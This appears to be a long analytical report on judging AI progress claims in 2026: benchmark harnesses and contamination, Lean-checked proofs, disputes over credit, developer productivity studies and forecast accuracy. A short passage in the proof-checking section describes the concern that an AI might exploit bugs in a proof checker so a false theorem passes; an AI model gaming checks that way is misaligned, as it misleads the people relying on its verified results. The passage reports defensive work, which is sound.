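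OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, set the 99.9% beside a score of 7.8% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had used the adapter and Sol the Standard harness. A footnote disclosed that Astra had run with different settings, but a reader who looked only at the two scores, as many news reports did, would credit the whole 92-point rise to the new model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, against Sol's 7.8%. The only figure for Sol with the adapter is a rough estimate of about 30%, which a Hacker News commenter called intenex quoted from OpenAI. Astra did far better than Sol in both comparisons, although Sol had been released only two months earlier, so the mismatched scores exaggerated an advance that was already very large.

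### Which harness is fair?

OpenAI had been arguing since July that the Standard harness understated its models' abilities. Its engineers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had beaten the game Pokémon FireRed, failed at two-dimensional puzzles. They found that the harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When they turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. ChatGPT uses both settings, so OpenAI argued that a test without them measures performance under conditions no customer would encounter.

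ARC Prize had good reason to keep its interface minimal, since a score obtained with a harness built around particular games mostly reflects the ingenuity of the people who built the harness. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one on a variant of one game, but 0% both ways on another game.

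In his reply to OpenAI, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, ruled out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to every customer, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* interprets this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

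The foundation now publishes both results because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under identical conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since the human testers could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. The 99.9% is a legitimate result, but it is not directly comparable with the 7.8%.

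It is less clear how much of the result is due to Astra alone. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, an older model that had officially scored 30.2%, cleared every level using a harness that Nvidia built.

### From under 1% to saturation

In April and May 2026 the leading models still scored below 1%, and ARC Prize's staff studied 160 recordings to find out why in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models often noticed what a key did without seeing how it could help them win, or mistook an unfamiliar game for Tetris or Breakout. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves despite misunderstanding what clicking did, and then got stuck on the second. A score for the first level alone would have overstated how well it understood the game.

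Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, Astra followed in September, and by mid-November OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models above 97%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100%. Astra's listed score is 99.95%, so at least some of these figures come from provider adapters, and the rise since March partly reflects the change of harness. Even so, sceptics who still cited the March scores in October as proof that AI cannot cope with novelty were badly out of date.

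Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. ARC-AGI-3 is now saturated for the three leading American developers, but some other developers' systems still score much lower. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% in October, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10% in September.

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that saturation would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this after Astra's result. The foundation builds each version around something that people can do and current AI cannot. A low score is therefore good evidence that a gap remains, but a high score shows only that this gap has closed. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most work. ARC Prize called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" and is looking for ways to test open-ended innovation next.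 It has a reason to keep finding gaps, but it would be unfair to accuse it of changing its standard here, because it stated the benchmark's limit in advance.

### Older tests and the ten tasks

The AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and the society thinks earlier GPT models already provide evidence on this. In the Lovelace Test, a system has to produce something its designers cannot explain from its design. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee, and Nils Nilsson's employment test requires a machine that can do the jobs people are paid to do. The society concludes that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI, and that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on several of the proposed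 dimensions.

Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. People who cite the proof as evidence that Astra is AGI are crediting Astra with the other model's abilities as well as its own.

The most concrete of the recent proposals comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI hype, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They drew up ten tasks for a bet about what AI will be able to do at the end of 2027, and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following a new film and knowing when to laugh, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and turning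 mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. They also include writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and Pulitzer-calibre books, and making Nobel-calibre discoveries.

Marcus cited the list when he complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. This seems right, because almost no well-educated adult could write a prize-winning screenplay or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. Three of the ten tasks are of this kind, so a system would have to complete at least one of them to reach eight. The list is still better than a bare declaration, because two people who disagree about AI wrote it before they knew the outcome.

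### Contamination

A benchmark score overstates a model's ability if the model's training data included the questions or close copies of them. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen without cheating, because developers train models on much of the internet, where test questions often end up.

ARC Prize found signs that models had been trained on material like its two earlier benchmarks, which used static grids with colours stored as numbers. While solving one such puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think mentioned in its reasoning that green was 3 and magenta was 6. The puzzles do use that code, but the testers' instructions had not included it, so the model had evidently seen a good deal of ARC material. A developer can also generate millions of imitation puzzles, have a model solve them and train it on the correct solutions, so that little in the real test is new to it. *ARC-AGI-3*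 was meant to resist this by keeping most games private and making them unlike the public ones. OpenAI states that its harness settings did not target the benchmark, but the training data could still have contained similar games, and outsiders can't tell from the score whether it did.

One remedy is to write new questions. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have read about those flaws, so it built a second version from flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that version. Contamination may explain some of the drop, but OpenAI warns that some of the newer flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. The new version also showed that Astra was much stronger than Sol, which scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when the testers loosened a limit on its number of turns.

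### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A driving test has good construct validity if the people who pass it drive safely afterwards. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a study led from the University of Oxford, reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts. About half of the benchmarks tested a quality, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", whose definition was vague or contested. Only 16% used statistical methods to check whether a difference between models could be due to chance.

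Chance can affect scores a good deal in small tests. If the 55 semi-private games are treated as a random sample of possible games, a score of 62.7% has a standard error of up to 6.5 percentage points (√(0.627 × 0.373 / 55) ≈ 0.065). A system that scored 58% would therefore not be clearly worse, but the rise from 7.8% is much too big to be explained by which games were in the set.

Another way to check a test's validity is to see whether a model that improves on it also improves on others. Astra's Standard score on ARC-AGI-3 was eight times Sol's, but Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* on launch day that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave both models 61 on its broad Intelligence Index. By OpenAI's figures, Astra also went from 22.4% to 64.6% on a scientific computing test and from 18.1% to 41.4% on an office automation test. These results suggest that the improvement is real but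 uneven. ARC-AGI-3 seems to measure skill at learning small, rule-bound worlds, which is part of general intelligence but a poor predictor of the rest.

### Who chooses the score, and who pays for the test

Developers can also raise a score by testing many versions and publishing the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a ranking in which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. It found that a few large companies could test several private versions of a model and release only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 versions before it launched Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions had scores that varied only by luck, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations above the versions' true level. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said that any developer could test models before release. Many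 of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the same ranking, but this does not affect the calculation.

OpenAI states on its launch page that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". The effort setting made almost no difference to Astra's score with the adapter, where all six settings scored above 96%, but with the Standard harness the best setting scored 45 points above the worst. Fortune compared archived copies and found that five published metrics had changed after the launch, according to The Next Web. Astra's hallucination rate, the share of answers with invented content, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run, in which case it should have published ranges.

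A different problem arises when an AI company funds a benchmark used to test its own models, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. Epoch AI, a research group, released this set of unpublished, very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with 2% for earlier models. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and that Epoch had held some back as a check. It also admitted that it should have been more open.

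The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This does not prove that OpenAI misused its access, because the public model differed from the one tested in December, and OpenAI may have used a stronger harness or more computing power. But outsiders could not rule out misuse, and benchmarks are largely meant to prevent that kind of doubt.

The dispute over privileged access has little bearing on what models can do now. OpenAI reports 97.6% for Astra on FrontierMath's hardest tier, and its page has listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at between 78% and 87.8% at different times. Anthropic did not commission the problems, so privileged access can't explain why today's models solve so many of them, though it could still help explain one company's narrow lead over another.

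### Best performance and consistent performance

Most benchmarks show what a model can do at its best, but an employer or a hospital also needs to know how often it fails at something it can usually do. On SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, so it sometimes failed at tasks it was able to do. The four-attempt figure suits a user who can easily recognise a correct answer. The single-attempt figure is more relevant to a user who needs the model to succeed every time, but even that overstates its reliability, because no model can succeed on four attempts in a row more often than it succeeds on one.

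Small error rates add up in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, and cannot notice or repair its mistakes, will finish a twenty-step task only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). Good agents repair many of their mistakes, but someone may have to watch them. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, which would count as a pass on most benchmarks, but he "had to sit there babysitting it for three hours".

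### Questions to ask of any score

A reader doesn't need technical training to ask these questions, and a developer with a sound result should be able to answer them in a page.

- What would the model have to do in practice for the claim to be true, and how closely do the test's tasks resemble that? If the answer is "not very", the score is a reason to run a closer test.
- Did both models in a comparison have the same harness, reasoning effort and budget? If not, ask for a pair of numbers that match.
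- Who wrote the questions, who paid for them, who ran the test, and could the developer see the questions beforehand?
- How many versions, settings and attempts lie behind the published figure? A range is more useful than a maximum.
- Which people set the human baseline, and does it include those who failed?
- How does the model do on questions written after its training ended?
- How often does it fail when someone repeats the same task, and what would one failure cost?
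- When did the test take place? On ARC-AGI-3 a score of 0.4% in the spring and one of 99.9% in September were both accurate when ARC Prize published them.

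## How are claimed discoveries and productivity gains checked?

Anyone who has a benchmark's questions can mark a model's answers against the answer key, but a discovery has no key because nobody knew the answer beforehand. A computer can now check a mathematical proof line by line, while checking a discovery in biology usually requires experiments. Claims that AI makes people more productive are harder still to check, because checking them means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the AI.

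### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, a researcher at the University of Manchester according to Futurism's *Do the Math*, runs a website that lists them as open or solved. In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave ChatGPT one of the problems listed as open, and it returned a reference to a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, then found published solutions to nine more problems in the same way, and partial solutions to another eleven.

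The claim became stronger as people repeated it. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Sellke described the ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers echoed him. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He marked a problem as open when he personally knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Weil deleted his post.

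Bloom could correct the claim without checking any mathematics, because the solutions were sound and only their novelty was in question. The corrected claim was still good news for mathematicians, who often struggle to find old results in obscure journals. Over the following months, AI tools helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to solved, according to a tally started by the mathematician Terence Tao. Most of this work was literature search, but in many cases the models combined existing theorems into a solution.

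### What a computer-checked proof settles

A formal proof spells out every step of an argument, down to the rules of logic, so that a computer can check it. People used to write these proofs slowly, by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had taken 11 days to generate a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, the proof language most popular among mathematicians.

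On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read in a day, but the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They applied four tests from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026).

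1. A person confirms that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. For the Riemann hypothesis this was easy, because Mathlib already contained a statement that experts had vetted.
2. Other people compile the code, which makes Lean process every line. Dozens of people did this and obtained the same output.
3. Software compares the theorem that the code proves with the statement from the first test, in case the proof establishes something slightly different. Two independent tools found an exact match.
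4. Separate programs check the finished proof again, in case Lean has a bug. Several programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

A dishonest proof could also assume its conclusion as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, shows that two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim. A mathematician who wants to know what Alpöge proved can read those two and let the computer check the rest.

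The fourth test became more important in 2026, when AI models got good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead of proving it. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has never seen an agent try this unless asked. He still built a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is sound. Con-leche accepted Alpöge's proof, so there is less room to doubt it than most published theorems, which often only a few referees have checked.

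### What the checker leaves to people

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that leaves out "positive" is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A specialist would notice this mistake quickly. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem that the company Axiom recently formalised, is much harder to check because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

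OpenAI's October 2026 release shows why the first test matters. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is only 0.4% of the manuscripts, but it counts just the errors found within a day, so the true rate could be higher.

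None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with Lean code, while about 45% of the whole set did. But Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard expected the other proofs to pass his tests, but as of mid-November nobody had run them systematically.

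The release was nonetheless a very large advance on the Erdős episode a year earlier. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so it reported results on roughly 9% of them. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). The average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). OpenAI published the number of attempts, which let readers judge how often the model succeeds.

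Lean also cannot check whether a theorem is new. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is valid, but Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s. Experts still have to search the literature, and authors still have to credit the work they build on. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported that mathematicians accused OpenAI in August of breaking academic norms in its papers. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI took responsibility for "the correctness of these results" and was meeting the usual standards for human mathematicians. Those standards cover more than correctness, and OpenAI seems to have accepted this by October, when it consulted an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study and promised better citations in future releases.

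### Who solved the Navier–Stokes problem?

The Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems worth $1 million each, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down, with speeds that become infinite. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that such a flow can break down, along with a Lean version, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

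The Lean proof establishes that the theorem is true, but mathematicians disagreed about whether it was the right theorem. OpenAI's proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, while many readers would assume the problem concerns a fluid with no outside force. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, released a proof of breakdown with no outside force, as Tao reported on his blog.

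The dispute over credit concerns what OpenAI knew in September. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and made a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI says it started work on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Its agents found a proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes both accounts.

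Buckmaster had put all his drafts into Codex. He says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before publication. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. If that is right, the model was not trained on the August breakthrough, but it might have been trained on the earlier drafts.

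OpenAI also argues that the two proofs differ significantly. Mathematicians can check this because both teams have published, and a real difference would be evidence against copying. The model could still have been influenced more subtly, for example by learning from the drafts which approaches look promising. Only OpenAI's training records could show whether this happened, and outsiders cannot inspect them.

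The rumour was a form of human guidance, because a company can spend money on a problem with more confidence if it believes someone else has just solved it. The agents wrote the proof, but people chose the problem and approved the budget based on news about human work. Willison estimates that OpenAI's whole effort, which covered several famous problems, would have cost $15 million at the public prices for GPT-6 Astra. About 43% of the output, worth roughly $6.5 million, went into Navier–Stokes.

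The best evidence on human guidance in the work on the Riemann hypothesis is Alpöge's own account. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge described steering the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge works for Anthropic, so he has an interest in Claude's reputation, but he also had an interest in claiming more of the credit for himself. The Lean files don't record who had which idea. Full transcripts of his sessions with Claude would show much more.

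### A discovery without a proof checker

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Bacteria use CRISPR to recognise and cut the DNA of invading viruses, and biologists have adapted it to edit genes, so any related system is interesting. But resemblance is weak evidence of usefulness, and in early October nobody yet knew what the new system did.

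Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the result was "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work, which the team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not read them, as The New York Times reports in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

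If Anthropic's answer is true, it rules out the most obvious ways the Copenhagen work could have leaked. It does not address Mestre's explanation, because staff could have steered the agents towards a promising family of enzymes without seeing anyone's transcripts. To test that, an outsider would need the instructions staff gave the agents, the list of candidates the agents produced, and a record of who chose the final one.

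Other biologists can check Anthropic's announcement by searching the same kind of data for the genes and running laboratory experiments to show what the enzymes do. Dated drafts from Copenhagen could show who found the system first. If the two teams worked independently, their agreement makes the system more likely to be real, though it makes Anthropic's discovery less novel. Experiments take far longer than a Lean check, so the announcement had plenty of time to spread before anyone could confirm its importance.

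### Does AI make programmers faster?

OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to "economically valuable work", so evidence about AI at work is directly relevant. Researchers have studied programmers most closely, partly because software companies keep detailed records of what their programmers produce.

A randomised trial is the most reliable way to find out whether a tool saves time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

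The trial tested early-2025 tools, so its measured effect is now dated, but its finding about self-reports will probably hold for longer. The developers were wrong even about the direction of the effect, although they were judging their own work on familiar projects. Employees' survey estimates of the time AI saves them are therefore poor evidence of actual savings.

METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR thought the estimates probably understated the benefit, because many developers refused to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the trial. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which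 made it hard to measure how long each task took.

### Activity, output and value

Because randomised trials have become difficult, researchers increasingly study what happens when whole companies adopt AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise.

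This is good evidence that the developers produced more code without an obvious collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence that the value of their work doubled. A developer who has to double the number of pull requests can split one change into two. At a constant reversal rate, doubling the number of changes also doubles the number of reversed changes that staff have to deal with.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

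Coding activity can grow faster than software output because making software also involves deciding what to build, reviewing and testing the code, and fixing what breaks. Suppose coding takes a share *p* of the time needed for a release, and AI makes coding *s* times faster while the other stages stay the same. The number of releases then rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*). A 180% increase in coding means *s* is 2.8. If coding takes 36% of the time, releases rise by a factor of 1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8), or about 1.3. That matches the 30% increase that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found, though other explanations could also fit. Under these assumptions, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%. A larger increase would require speeding up the other stages, and AI may well help with those too.

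Output can grow faster than economic value because a new program is worth little until someone uses it. People have limited time to try new software, and much of it competes with programs they already have. Downloads are an imperfect measure of value, however. They exclude software that a company builds for its own staff, and a release that fixes a serious security flaw may be very valuable without attracting new users. New products can also take years to gain customers, so early studies may understate the eventual benefit.

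### OpenAI's figures on its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) is one of the more detailed published accounts of AI at work inside an AI company. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In October they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

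The rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% may matter more than it appears to, because someone has to check the agents' work. Suppose a researcher hands over three-hour tasks and spends an hour checking each result. At a success rate of 23%, the researcher saves an average of 41 minutes per task but spends 60 minutes checking, so handing over the work wastes time. At 46%, the saving is 83 minutes and the agent becomes useful. If checking takes only half an hour, the agent was already useful in March. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long checking takes. The computation also costs money, and the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

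The figures also depend on which tasks researchers gave the agents. The 23-point rise understates the improvement if researchers assigned harder tasks as their trust grew, and overstates it if they learned to avoid tasks that the agents usually failed. An outsider could separate these effects by giving the March and October agents the same random sample of tasks. OpenAI measured its own agents, and nobody outside the company has repeated the measurement, although METR has examined internal data on a similar question at Anthropic.

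Even if an outsider confirmed all of OpenAI's figures, they would not show whether a system had met the company's definition of AGI. The figures cover tasks that take a few hours in one occupation, at a company whose staff know AI unusually well and can afford to use a lot of it. The definition also includes work such as nursing, teaching and building houses. Evidence that a system meets it would have to come from many occupations, and from employers that don't sell AI.

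## Whose forecasts of AI progress have held up?

OpenAI's productivity figures describe work its agents have already done, so an outsider with enough access could check them today. Nobody can check a claim that AGI will arrive by 2029 until that year, but a policymaker can look at how the forecaster's earlier predictions turned out.

A forecaster's reputation is a poor substitute for a record of accurate forecasts. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Their credentials did not show which of them were right.

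### How to score a forecast

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who answers "50%" to everything scores 0.25.

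Suppose Anna and Boris each forecast the same ten developments in AI, and three of them happen. Boris gives every one a 90% chance, while Anna gives every one 30%. One of the three is an AI gold medal in mathematics that most people had thought absurd. Boris scores 0.01 on that question and Anna scores 0.49 (lower is better), so journalists want to interview Boris. But over all ten questions Anna averages 0.21 ((3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10), while Boris averages 0.57 ((3 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.81) / 10), which is worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50% every time.

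Anna is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts aren't very useful because she can't tell likely developments from unlikely ones. A third forecaster who gave 80% to the three developments that happened and 10% to the other seven would have an average squared error of 0.019.

The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, to an outcome that occurred in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Brier scores for those forecasts are 0.95 and 0.84, where 0 is best and 1 is worst. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see a 2.3% event happen about once in 43 tries, so one such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting. Several misses in the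 same direction are stronger evidence, but errors on AI questions tend to be correlated, because a person who underestimates progress in general will be too low on mathematics, programming and revenue.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but Todd thinks a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

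Some forecasts were far too low. In August 2025 Todd predicted that the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark would reach 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AGI arrives unusually fast, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

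Almost nobody foresaw how soon AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey about when AI would solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, 28 years after the Navier–Stokes proof. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". But Schmidt, like Boris, got one forecast right, which is little evidence that his other predictions are reliable.

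Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He assumed that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly slow down again. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so if scores keep growing at the same proportional rate, a score of 10% will reach 20% in the same amount of time, and a forecaster who adds two points and expects 12% will soon be far behind.

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right.

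A separate review found smaller errors over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people's predictions of where several measures would stand at the end of 2025.

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
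| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the main national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Where the table gives two starting figures, OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open.

These forecasters were mostly enthusiasts, recruited through social media and the newsletter of the website AI Digest. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They still underestimated revenue by almost half, and they overestimated how much the public would worry. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

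Forecasters who expected AGI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Accuracy on next year's benchmarks therefore doesn't show whose long-range AGI forecasts to believe. Two people can agree on every score in the table and still expect AGI at different times because they disagree about whether high scores lead to it.

### Which questions count

Todd chose what to review after he knew the outcomes. He drew on his March 2025 article, in which he argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, on questions from a forecasting panel he joined that August, and on well-known surveys and scenarios. Most of his figures concern benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. Forecasters like such questions because the answers are public and numerical, but AI companies work hard to raise these numbers. Todd might have reached a different verdict if he had reviewed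 predictions about household robots or hospital waiting lists. Critics had accused him of believing company hype, so he had some reason to welcome the result, although he reports his own misses in detail.

His favourable verdict on company leaders is the hardest to assess. Leaders usually make predictions in speeches and interviews, so a reviewer has to decide which ones to include and how to interpret them. Calling the leaders "a little" too optimistic also seems generous, since something that takes 18 months instead of six has taken three times as long.

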